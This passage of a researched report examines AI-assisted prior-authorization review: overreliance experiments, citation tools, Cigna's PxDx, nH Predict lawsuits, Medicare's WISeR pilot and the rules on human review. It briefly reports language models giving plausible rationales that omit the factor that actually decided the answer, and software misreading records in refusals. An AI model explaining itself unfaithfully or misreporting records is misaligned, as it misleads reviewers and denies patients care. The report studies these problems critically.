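| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral on a disease to mean that the patient didn't have it. Every clinician in that group had been required to confirm that a deferral wasn't a prediction either way, so a brief disclaimer is unlikely to fix this. The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and only 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that people can learn what a deferral means.

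The experiment also favored the method, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system would have to choose by confidence. For a payer, the risk is that an agent reports criteria A and B as met and leaves C blank for the reviewer, who then treats C as unmet. A reviewer is less likely to misread "Not documented", with the searches listed beneath it, than a blank.

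### When checking is cheaper than searching

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Describing how the AI reasoned doesn't by itself make the answer verifiable. They add that in most tasks no explanation makes verification easy, which would account for the many experiments in which explanations failed to help.

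*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they gain from being right. When the researchers made a task harder to do unaided, people used the explanations more and over-relied on the AI less. Explanations that were harder to understand had the opposite effect, and a cash bonus for correct work reduced over-reliance. If people weigh effort this way, a reviewer with a full queue and a tool that is usually right may be making a sensible choice by skipping the citation links.

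The 2023 vignette study fits the theory well. A highlighted patch on a chest X-ray shows which area the model relied on, but the clinician still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia. Chanda's results fit the theory less well. A textbook passage does let a physician check an answer, and physicians who found no support in the passage were very good at resisting wrong advice. They had trouble when the passage discussed the right disease without settling the question, because checking felt possible and they believed they had done it.

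Facts in a file should be easier to verify than diagnoses. The best test of this comes from debt lawsuits. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule by default, but staff must first confirm that the creditor's papers meet a list of legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool for this check that closely resembles a payer's tool (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It takes one requirement at a time, extracts quotations from a file of about 55 pages, uses a program to find them in the original, and only then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The reviewer can open the page with the quotation highlighted.

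After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, half with the tool and half without. With the tool, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, up from about 88%, and 25.9% faster. Accuracy improved most on requirements where the reader has to search many pages for a fact. It rose from 78% to 88% for the date of the last payment, but only from 90% to 91% for a requirement that involves comparing figures in two known places.

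Most of the improvement on the payment date came from fewer wrongful rejections. The published rates imply that, in 204 reviews per group, students without the tool rejected about 42 sound claims on that point, compared with about 23 for students with it. Both groups caught nearly all of the 32 real defects. If this carried over to payers, the main benefit of a link would be that reviewers less often report a criterion as undocumented when the proof is deep in the record.

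The students accepted some wrong recommendations where the unaided group answered correctly, but they caught most of the tool's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the tool alone, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The physicians in Chanda's study never did better than CORA. People seem to improve more on a tool's accuracy when they can compare a claim with a date or an amount on the page.

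Worledge and colleagues compared the whole tool with no tool, so the recommendations may have mattered more than the citations. The students were also new to the work and had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average four. A reviewer with only four minutes might save more time with the tool, or might stop opening the links.

### Nurses, auditors and payer reviewers

AI has also made reviewers of medical records more accurate, but it has not consistently saved them time. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomized evaluation in which staff checked patients' records against a trial's entry criteria, a task very like prior authorization. Across 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, reviewers were 76.5% accurate with AI and 71.1% without it, and the average review took 37.4 minutes with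 AI and 37.8 without. An interim analysis of only 74 patients, reported by Clinical Trials Arena in 2024, had found that nurses using the software were both more accurate and faster, but the time saving disappeared in the full trial. The researchers also found that automation bias limited performance in some areas.

*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* reports a much larger gain. Reviewers extracted facts from eye surgery records with 82.28% accuracy by hand and 97.07% with AI assistance. The software found postoperative complications that people had overlooked, especially in the files of patients with many later visits.

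*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying payer reviewers. Headway, a US network of mental health providers, employs licensed therapists to audit intake notes against a 13-item checklist. In August 2025, it began showing them Claude Sonnet 4's "pass" or "fail" verdict on each item, with a short rationale citing text from the note. The researchers compared ten auditors' work on 9,711 notes before the change and 2,677 after.

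Average review time fell 8%, from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes. The overall pass rate rose by only about 2 points, but changes on individual items ranged from −35 to +35 points. The biggest shifts came on items where auditors agreed with the AI almost every time. For instance, auditors passed more notes on trauma history and fewer on whether the treatment plan was evidence-based. The AI may have pointed out a trauma history that auditors used to miss, or the auditors may have stopped checking. McLeod and colleagues can't tell which, because nobody independently established the right answers. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, two more months of practice could also explain some of the time saved.

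Headway doesn't use these audits to deny payment. Researchers have hardly studied the people who decide whether to deny payment, and there seems to be no published controlled experiment that varies the citations or confidence levels shown to payer reviewers. Figures on how quickly insurers' staff work, where they exist, don't show whether reviewers catch errors, because a fast review may be efficient or careless.

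Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong recommendations with evidence that supports them, evidence that only matches the topic, evidence that contradicts them, or no evidence. A payer could run it cheaply on thousands of its old requests, and could first have independent clinicians settle the right answers.

### Errors with no link to open

A citation lets reviewers compare a claim with its source, which can reveal a fact that the agent misread but not evidence that the agent left out.

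If the agent never opened the scanned discharge letter, its finding of "not documented" will be wrong even though its link to the referral is accurate. The reviewer would have to search the file to find the letter, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

None of the citation experiments measured how citations affect whether reviewers notice a missing paper. Chanda's questions all came from the 45.5% of a larger set for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. In the courthouse study, the closest task to finding a missing paper was checking that every owner of the debt was documented. There were only six real defects of this kind, and students caught half of them with or without the tool.

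In the eye surgery study, people and software overlooked different things, which suggests a partial remedy. If a reviewer and an agent each search the file before seeing the other's list, a letter that only one of them found will show up as a disagreement. This requires a full human review, so a payer might reserve it for proposed denials that rest on "not documented". It would be less work to list the documents that the agent didn't open or couldn't read. Headway's system already has to search explicitly for items such as suicidal thoughts and record when it finds nothing, but McLeod and colleagues didn't test whether auditors act on those records.

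### Designs for the review screen

Asking reviewers to record their own finding before they see the AI's is the most popular proposal, and it has some supporting evidence. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion first or second, but this doesn't show that either order is better. Chanda's physicians always answered first, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer.

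The stronger argument for answering first is that it leaves a record. A payer that stores both the reviewer's first finding and the final one can count how often the agent changed a reviewer's finding, and auditors can check whether those changes were improvements. Headway had no such record for individual notes. But answering first uses up most of the time the tool would save, so it makes more sense for a sample of cases, or for the one criterion in doubt, than for every request.

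There is only indirect support for showing reviewers contrary evidence. In Kim's experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People were right 30.3% of the time with the inconsistent explanations and 16.7% with the consistent ones. The two sets of explanations were for different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people notice a conflict when it is shown to them. For the injection request, the screen could put "some improvement" from the discharge letter next to "still unable to sit through a working day" from the later clinic note, whatever the agent recommends.

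There is even less evidence for delaying the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which Chanda and colleagues cite, found that cognitive forcing, or design that makes people think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance. None of the medical trials described here tested a delay, and a reviewer with a long queue could easily use the wait to work on another case.

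These trials also didn't test requiring reviewers to give a reason for agreeing with the AI. Given a free-text box, reviewers would probably just write "agree with AI". It might work better to ask them to mark the words in the record that prove the criterion is met. A reviewer about to accept the referral as evidence for C would then have to look in it for words showing that treatment failed, and would find none.

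## How has human review worked in insurers' and Medicare's use of AI?

The volunteers in those experiments had minutes for each case and knew researchers were measuring their accuracy. Payers' staff work under different conditions, which outsiders have learned about mainly from leaked documents, lawsuits and public-records requests. Three cases have drawn the most attention: Cigna's PxDx system, the nH Predict tool in lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana, and Medicare's WISeR pilot. In all three, clinicians are at least formally responsible for refusals.

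### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a matching rule, not a language model. Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it will pay for a given test or procedure, and software compares that list with the codes on each claim. If the codes match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial.

ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. The evidence for this is their own accounts, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record.

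One of the denied claims was for a vitamin D test, which an outside reviewer later found medically necessary because the patient was at risk of fractures. Comparing two codes can't detect a risk that is documented only in the medical record.

Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and does not use AI. It added that the check happens after treatment, so a denial doesn't stop anyone from getting care. This reply reasonably defends the matching rule but doesn't explain what the doctors' signatures added. Better evidence links wouldn't have helped, because a reviewer who spends a second on a claim has no time to open one.

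### nH Predict

nH Predict is a statistical tool, and again not a language model. It came from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient who is leaving the hospital with records of about six million earlier patients, and predicts how long this one will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation facility. The insurer's staff see the predicted length of stay.

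A prediction of this kind is based on similar patients, but a coverage criterion has to be judged on the patient's own condition. Similar patients may have gone home after 17 days on average, but this patient may still need skilled nursing on day 17. The 0.70 for criterion C in the invented case had the same fault, because it was based on what usually happens to people with a referral.

In two lawsuits filed in late 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth and Humana used the predictions to cut off care that the patients' own doctors considered necessary. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. A reviewer held to that target has little room to disagree with the software, even if the information on the screen is good.

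UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict helps staff and families plan a patient's care but does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Humana said that it keeps a person involved whenever it uses such tools and that physicians make its adverse decisions.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth but let two contract claims continue. The plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so those claims depend on whether people made those decisions. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling did not decide whether the tool denied anyone's care.

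A Senate subcommittee obtained some of the insurers' internal documents and published a report in October 2024. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but the figures don't separate the effect of nH Predict from other changes. The subcommittee also found that a UnitedHealthcare working group had explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to withdraw its weakest denials, or only the ones patients were likely to fight. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterized its practices.

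### What appeals can show about errors

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It also alleges that about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the reversals amount to fewer than two in every thousand denials and provide almost no evidence about whether the other denials were correct.

KFF's 80.7% reversal rate for Medicare Advantage has the same weakness in a milder form. Only 11.5% of denials were appealed, so insurers reversed 9.3% of all denials and upheld 2.2% on appeal, leaving 88.5% uncontested. The reviewers' error rate could be anywhere from zero, if every reversal came from newly supplied documents and every other denial was correct, to about 98%, if every reversed or unappealed denial was wrong. Appeals data alone can't narrow that range. The inspector general's audit could, because its 13%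 figure came from a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody had appealed.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) quotes a researcher who says that frequent reversals raise questions about whether many denials should have happened. Such reversals are a good reason to review the denial files.

Reversals of denials would be more informative if payers recorded the reason for each one. A reversal with no new notes from the physician usually means that someone missed a page, misapplied the policy or made a debatable judgment. If denials on one criterion were repeatedly reversed this way, the payer would know to check how its software and reviewers apply that criterion.

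ProPublica found that Cigna had expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so a low appeal rate does not prove that denials are accurate.

### WISeR's six vendors and their clinicians

Unlike the other two, WISeR is a pilot built around AI from the start. It began in January 2026, covers traditional Medicare in six states, and is due to run through 2031. CMS assigned one company to each state. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists them as Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

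The software compares a patient's record with Medicare's existing criteria. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* describes first checking the provider's enrollment and the procedure's eligibility, then comparing the clinical documents with the coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells vendors to use "enhanced technology" and mentions AI and machine learning, but doesn't prescribe a type. A vendor could comply by using a language model that reads notes, a set of fixed rules, or both.

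Software may approve a request without human review, but before the vendor sends a refusal, a clinician must review the request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the clinician must have relevant expertise. The guide's instructions for these reviews set no minimum reading time and don't require clinicians to reach their own conclusion before they see the software's output.

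Early figures from Texas might show how often clinicians overrule the software, but two sources describe them differently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit, sued CMS for records about the pilot. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) cites officials as saying that 62% of requests were initially approved, rising to 84% after human review. On that account, clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not, which would be strong evidence that they don't simply follow it. But *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, describes the 62% as the share approved on the physician's first try. In that case, a clinician had already signed the refusals for the other 38%, and the later approvals may reflect resubmissions with better paperwork.

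EFF also compares the 84% with an approval rate above 92% in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is unfair to the vendors because Medicare Advantage plans review many kinds of care, while WISeR covers a short list of services that CMS chose because it suspected waste.

### What a vendor earns from a refusal

CMS pays the vendors only for refusals. For a refused request, the guide's method amounts to:

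payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is Medicare's average recent spending on an encounter for that service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the rate at which Medicare's contractors already denied such claims as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that vendors aren't paid for savings Medicare was already making. If the benchmark for an injection were $400 and the discount 5%, a vendor with a multiplier of 1 would earn $95. When a provider skips the request and the vendor denies the claim after treatment, CMS applies the same rate to the payment it avoided.

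Published accounts disagree about the vendors' share. EFF's complaint, citing a January 2026 news report, gives "as much as 20 percent", while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* gives up to 25%. Under CMS's own guide, the share is 25% before the adjustments, which lower it. For a service with a 20% discount, it would fall to 20%. CMS also revised the payment method in December 2025, so the 20% figure in EFF's complaint may predate the change.

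CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains why the agency thinks its payment method won't reward wrongful refusals. A vendor earns nothing for a refusal if a resubmission or appeal succeeds, and CMS can take back money already paid. The vendor receives at most one payment per patient and service but has to process unlimited resubmissions at its own expense. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment from a vendor or remove it from the pilot.

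These rules penalize a wrongful refusal only if somebody contests it. In the invented case, the vendor could refuse the injection because the file doesn't document criterion C. If the practice then sends notes showing four weeks of failed physiotherapy and wins approval within 120 days, the vendor has done the work twice and gets no payment. If the practice gives up, the vendor gets its payment, even if the patient attended every session.

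The audits therefore matter a great deal, but they have little direct effect on vendors' pay. According to EFF, low quality scores reduce a vendor's payments by only 5–10%. A vendor that lost 10% could recover it by issuing 11% more refusals that qualify for payment, so deterrence has to come mainly from the threat of removal. HEALTH CARE un-covered quotes a warning from CMS's actuary that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

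### Late answers and thousands of refusals

Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, presented about the first 1,000 pages of records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit. The records cover the pilot's first months. CMS expects an answer within 72 hours, but January data for two vendors show that many requests took longer. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days.

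Together, two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Virtix, which refused more requests than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes these as thousands of inappropriate denials, but a count of refusals can't show whether they were inappropriate. Some requests presumably lacked required documents, and others may have been for care that Medicare doesn't cover. Still, a refusal rate above one half is odd enough that CMS should have had an independent reviewer reread a sample.

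Innovaccer, by contrast, planned to approve every request until its software was ready. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that the software lacked some functions and that it had not finished testing. It wrote that "auto-affirming is the only path available" because CMS would not delay the start. A status report from April listed features that were still incomplete or untested.

Answers could be slow even when the plan was to approve everything. In feedback forms from March, Ohio practices complained of long waits and unanswered messages, and one had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number. Practices need that number for billing, and it comes from Medicare's claims system, not the vendor's AI.

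*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a second release, in October, of more than 800 pages. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months of the launch, CMS had asked at least four of the six vendors for explanations or corrective plans because of delays, technical failures and poor communication with providers.

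EFF asked for any tests of the vendors' technology for accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations. Its list of the records released so far includes contracts, 66 companies' applications and a guide to CMS's audits and quality measures, but no test results. CMS is still releasing documents, so such results may exist. For now, the public has no accuracy figure for any of the six systems.

### Denials that look like software errors

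Some physicians believe they have seen the software's mistakes. *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, a KFF Health News article published by CBS News, describes a Tulsa radiologist, James Webb, who documented four times that a patient had no numbness. The request was still refused, with numbness given as the reason. A doctor in Arizona requested approval for a neck injection and received a refusal that referred to the middle of the back. An insurance supervisor at an Oklahoma clinic said reviewers had asked for images that were already in the file.

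A language model or a tired person could make all three errors. One of them, dropping the word "no", is an error that a loose quotation check can also miss. The physicians see only the refusal, so they can't tell whether the software misread the record and the clinician accepted the misreading, or the clinician misread the record unaided. Either way, the required human review did not catch the error. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the vendor for Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any hallucinations. CMS thanked providers for their feedback and did not address the suspected errors directly.

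EFF argues that having a human in the loop is probably not enough. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) says EFF is concerned about whether reviewers have the time and authority to override the software. PxDx raises the concern about time, and the alleged targets at naviHealth raise the concern about authority. There is no comparable evidence, good or bad, about WISeR's clinicians.

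### The case for the pilot

CMS's first arguments for review are cost and patient safety. Financial Express cites KFF's finding that the services under review cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes, which are used to cover wounds. Average spending each time a provider used one rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. It's hard to argue that Medicare should have kept paying for skin substitutes without review. Needless procedures also expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection.

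CMS wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible, and points out that a provider with an approval knows in advance that Medicare will pay. Friese told KFF Health News that Humata's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. That figure leaves out every request whose data were judged insufficient, so it isn't an overall approval rate. An agent that overlooks a discharge letter would put the request in that excluded group. Still, if the figure is right, most well-documented requests in Oklahoma don't wait for a person.

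Consistency is also a reasonable aim. The guide directs vendors to apply the same documentation requirements in every review. Software can do this more reliably than a large staff, but it can also repeat the same misreading just as reliably across reviews.

CMS also plans to exempt providers whose requests are usually approved. A provider qualifies with at least ten requests in an assessment period and an approval rate of 90% or more, and keeps the exemption for at least a year. The vendor may ask for records on up to ten of the provider's claims a year to check that it still qualifies. The exemption removes paperwork for careful practices and leaves clinicians more time for doubtful requests.

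Despite the promised speed, procedures in Washington State took four to eight weeks to complete in the pilot's first months, up from two, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office that used a hospital association's April survey. Those times may have improved since.

### Fewer injections

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first independent measurement of the pilot's effect in a JAMA research letter in October 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), they used a database of more than 310 million patient records to count the visits in which traditional Medicare patients received the listed services. They then compared the change from 2024–2025 to the first half of 2026 in the six pilot states with the change in the rest of the country.

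Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, or about 110 visits per state per month. The other listed services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget notes that services not subject to prior authorization did not change significantly, so the new requirement likely caused the drop.

AI didn't necessarily cause the drop. The six states began prior authorization and AI-assisted review on the same day, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and a program staffed entirely by people might have had the same result. Some of the drop may also come from physicians deciding that the paperwork isn't worthwhile or patients going elsewhere, rather than from refusals. One Oklahoma rancher told KFF Health News that he might travel to Kansas for his injections, which would count as a reduction in Oklahoma.

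The effect on injections also faded. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports that injections were down roughly 21% in the first quarter and 9% in the second. The decline in the other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. Early confusion and backlogs would explain a temporary dip in injections, as would physicians learning what to document.

Neprash said the key question they can't yet answer is whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. A count of visits doesn't show whether the missing patients met Medicare's criteria or what happened to them afterwards. In the invented case, the canceled injection would count toward the fall in visits whether the patient had skipped physiotherapy or completed it without relief. To tell these apart, someone would have to draw a random sample of refused and abandoned requests, collect the full records, including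 notes that never reached the vendor, and follow the patients' pain and later treatment. Johns Hopkins Medicine points out that health plans already hold claims data that researchers could use to study such outcomes.

### What outsiders can inspect

When a request fails, the physician receives a letter and the patient gets a copy. CMS requires the letter to contain a detailed explanation and instructions for resubmitting. The guide's list of minimum contents doesn't include the software's recommendation, its confidence level or a link to the page that the reviewer relied on. The physician can ask to speak with one of the vendor's clinicians, who may or may not have those details.

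After reviewing a claim for care already given, the vendor must also send its review log to Medicare's contractor, and it must keep and share the relevant documents if there is an appeal. The guide doesn't specify that these records include what the software searched, retrieved or proposed. A log that recorded only the clinician's conclusion wouldn't help explain why Webb's request failed.

The contracts, status reports and counts of decisions that became public because EFF sued do not trace individual cases. For PxDx, the most revealing evidence was a count of denials and the time spent on them. CMS could publish the same figures for WISeR without exposing patient data or vendor code. It could also report how often clinicians approve a request that the software did not, and how many refusals are later reversed on the same file. Physicians need more specific information. If Webb's letter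 had quoted the sentence about numbness and given its page, he could have pointed out the missing "no" in a single reply.

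## What do laws and rules require to be explained, recorded and reviewed?

CMS did not require the vendor to quote the sentence about numbness in its letter to James Webb. Other rules require software makers to explain recommendations, payers to give reasons for refusals, and clinicians to review individual cases. Which rules apply to the same agent depends partly on whether it advises the payer or the physician who wants to give the injection.

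### Software that a clinician can check

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, takes some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision, not a patient's.
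- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Software for diagnosis or treatment that fails any of the four criteria remains a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Depending on the risk, its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, which can make the software slower and more expensive to bring to market.

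*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's final guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the conditions but isn't legally binding. To support independent review, FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and the data and studies behind it. FDA also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or corrupted information.

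In one of FDA's examples, a tool that lists treatment options for kidney failure passes because it shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and whether the record lacks any expected information. By the same standard, a tool that recommends an epidural injection to a physician should identify the guideline it used and report if it found no physiotherapy notes.

Another example that fails is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites but doesn't adequately disclose which information the tool takes from the record, how the training and test cases were distributed, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

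That last item is difficult for a language model. It can always list key variables, but the experiments with hints showed that the list may omit the one that decided the answer. FDA suggests usability testing in some cases, but it doesn't recommend testing whether the displayed reasons produced the recommendation. A developer could therefore present a plausible rationale in good faith without knowing whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

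FDA also considers that software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

The current guidance is more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation. In FDA's view, a specific directive does more than support a professional's judgment, so the software would ordinarily be a device. But FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In one of its examples, which is close to the injection case, software assigns each patient with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative treatment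 or referral to a spine surgeon, based on history, symptom duration and documented findings.

Payers' software mostly falls outside these rules. A tool that decides whether to pay for a treatment, rather than whether to give it, may not be a medical device. The Cures Act separately excludes administrative software for health care facilities, including software that determines eligibility for benefits. FDA's reasoning about time would apply equally to a claims reviewer with a long queue, but the reviewer doesn't benefit from it.

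### Source information in health records

A second set of federal rules covers decision support inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and physicians need certified software to avoid cuts in Medicare payments. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software in 2024.

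Since the start of 2025, certified software has had to give users "source attributes" for its decision support. For a predictive tool, these include how the developer designed and tested it and how clinicians should use it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. The attributes describe the tool in general and don't link a particular finding to a page in a patient's file. For example, a physician could learn how the developer tested a tool that recommends injections, but not why the tool recommended one for a particular patient.

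These requirements apply until December 28, 2026, when ONC's final rule removing them takes effect. ONC proposed the change in December 2025 and published the final rule on October 28, 2026. The rule also removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026).

ONC gave its reasons in the proposal (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at a source attribute, or that the requirement had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm. It had predicted that better tools for detecting sepsis would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it found no sign of those savings. Developers also objected that the rules applied to certified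 products but not to other companies' competing products.

The point about unequal treatment is reasonable. The evidence on use is weaker, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year and nobody had to publish figures on who opened the information. The developers who reported that clinicians didn't use the information also bore the cost of supplying it. The most likely reader is a hospital committee choosing a tool, and the committee might need the information only once.

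Hospitals and clinicians objected that the removal leaves them to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). They can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small practice has less bargaining power than a hospital chain. ONC has left open the possibility of returning to AI oversight in a later rule. It kept its certification criteria for electronic prior authorization.

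### Reasons for a refusal

Payers, by contrast, must explain their refusals. Medicare Advantage plans must state the specific reasons for a denial in a form that patients can understand. Since January 2026, the CMS Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule has also required payers to give a specific reason when they refuse a provider's request. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal insurance marketplace, but it doesn't apply to drugs. It also requires these payers to publish their denial rates.

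The Department of Labor's claims rule for employer health plans is more demanding in some ways. The plan must give the specific reason for denying a claim, cite the provision it relied on, and describe any further information the patient needs to supply and why. If the reason is medical necessity, the plan must explain the clinical judgment as it applies to the patient, or offer to do so free of charge on request.

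Suppose the payer refuses the epidural injection with the sentence "The request does not meet our medical necessity criteria." That reason is generic and shouldn't satisfy either CMS's rule or the Department of Labor's. "The record does not document four weeks of failed conservative care" would probably count as specific under both, because it identifies criterion C. But a payer could print that sentence on all refusals of this type, much as Medicare's code WM044 attaches a standard reason to them.

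A specific reason can also be wrong, like the one Webb received. If the agent missed a scanned discharge letter, the sentence about criterion C would also be specific but wrong. The physician might assume that the letter never arrived and resend it, even though the payer already had it. A list of the documents the payer opened would expose this mistake, but the rules don't require one.

### Review of the individual patient

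CMS revised its Medicare Advantage rules for 2024 to require plans to base coverage decisions on the individual patient. A plan must consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, and apply Medicare's own coverage criteria where they fully determine whether care is covered. If the plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review the decision first.

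In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they may use algorithms to assist with these decisions, but that an algorithm using a larger data set instead of the patient's own history and notes would not comply. A prediction based on similar patients, like nH Predict's, therefore can't justify ending a particular patient's care. CMS proposed further safeguards for AI later that year but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

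As in the WISeR pilot, clinicians have no minimum reading time and don't have to reach their own finding before they see the software's.

Several states have gone further, in noticeably different words.

| State law | In force from | Limit on denials |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must decide after considering the patient's history and circumstances. |
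| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. |

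Suppose an agent reports that C is undocumented and recommends refusal, and a doctor signs without opening the file. In Nebraska, the payer could argue that the software was not the sole basis for the refusal because a doctor agreed with it. Signing this way would breach California's law, which requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, and Arizona's, which requires independent judgment. But to show the breach, a regulator would need a record of what the doctor opened and for how long, which a signature doesn't provide.

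The Texas wording could prohibit much more. If a doctor adopts the agent's recommendation after reading the file, the software has arguably "partly" made the determination. A payer could reply that the doctor made it and the software only advised. Under the stricter reading, payers could use AI to approve requests but would have to keep its findings away from anyone considering a refusal.

California's ban on delay also creates a problem when software asks for missing notes on its own, because the patient waits while the physician's staff find them. A cautious payer there might have a clinician approve each request, but that would add another wait.

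California also comes closer than most states to regulating accuracy. Payers must periodically review their tools' performance and outcomes and revise the tools to improve accuracy and reliability, and regulators may inspect the tools. Maryland's HB 820, in force since October 2025, has similar wording but requires a review at least quarterly. Neither law sets a measure or a minimum score, so a payer might treat a count of its appeals as a review.

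These state laws don't protect everyone. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and state insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly. A Californian in a Medicare Advantage plan therefore depends on CMS's rules instead of SB 1120.

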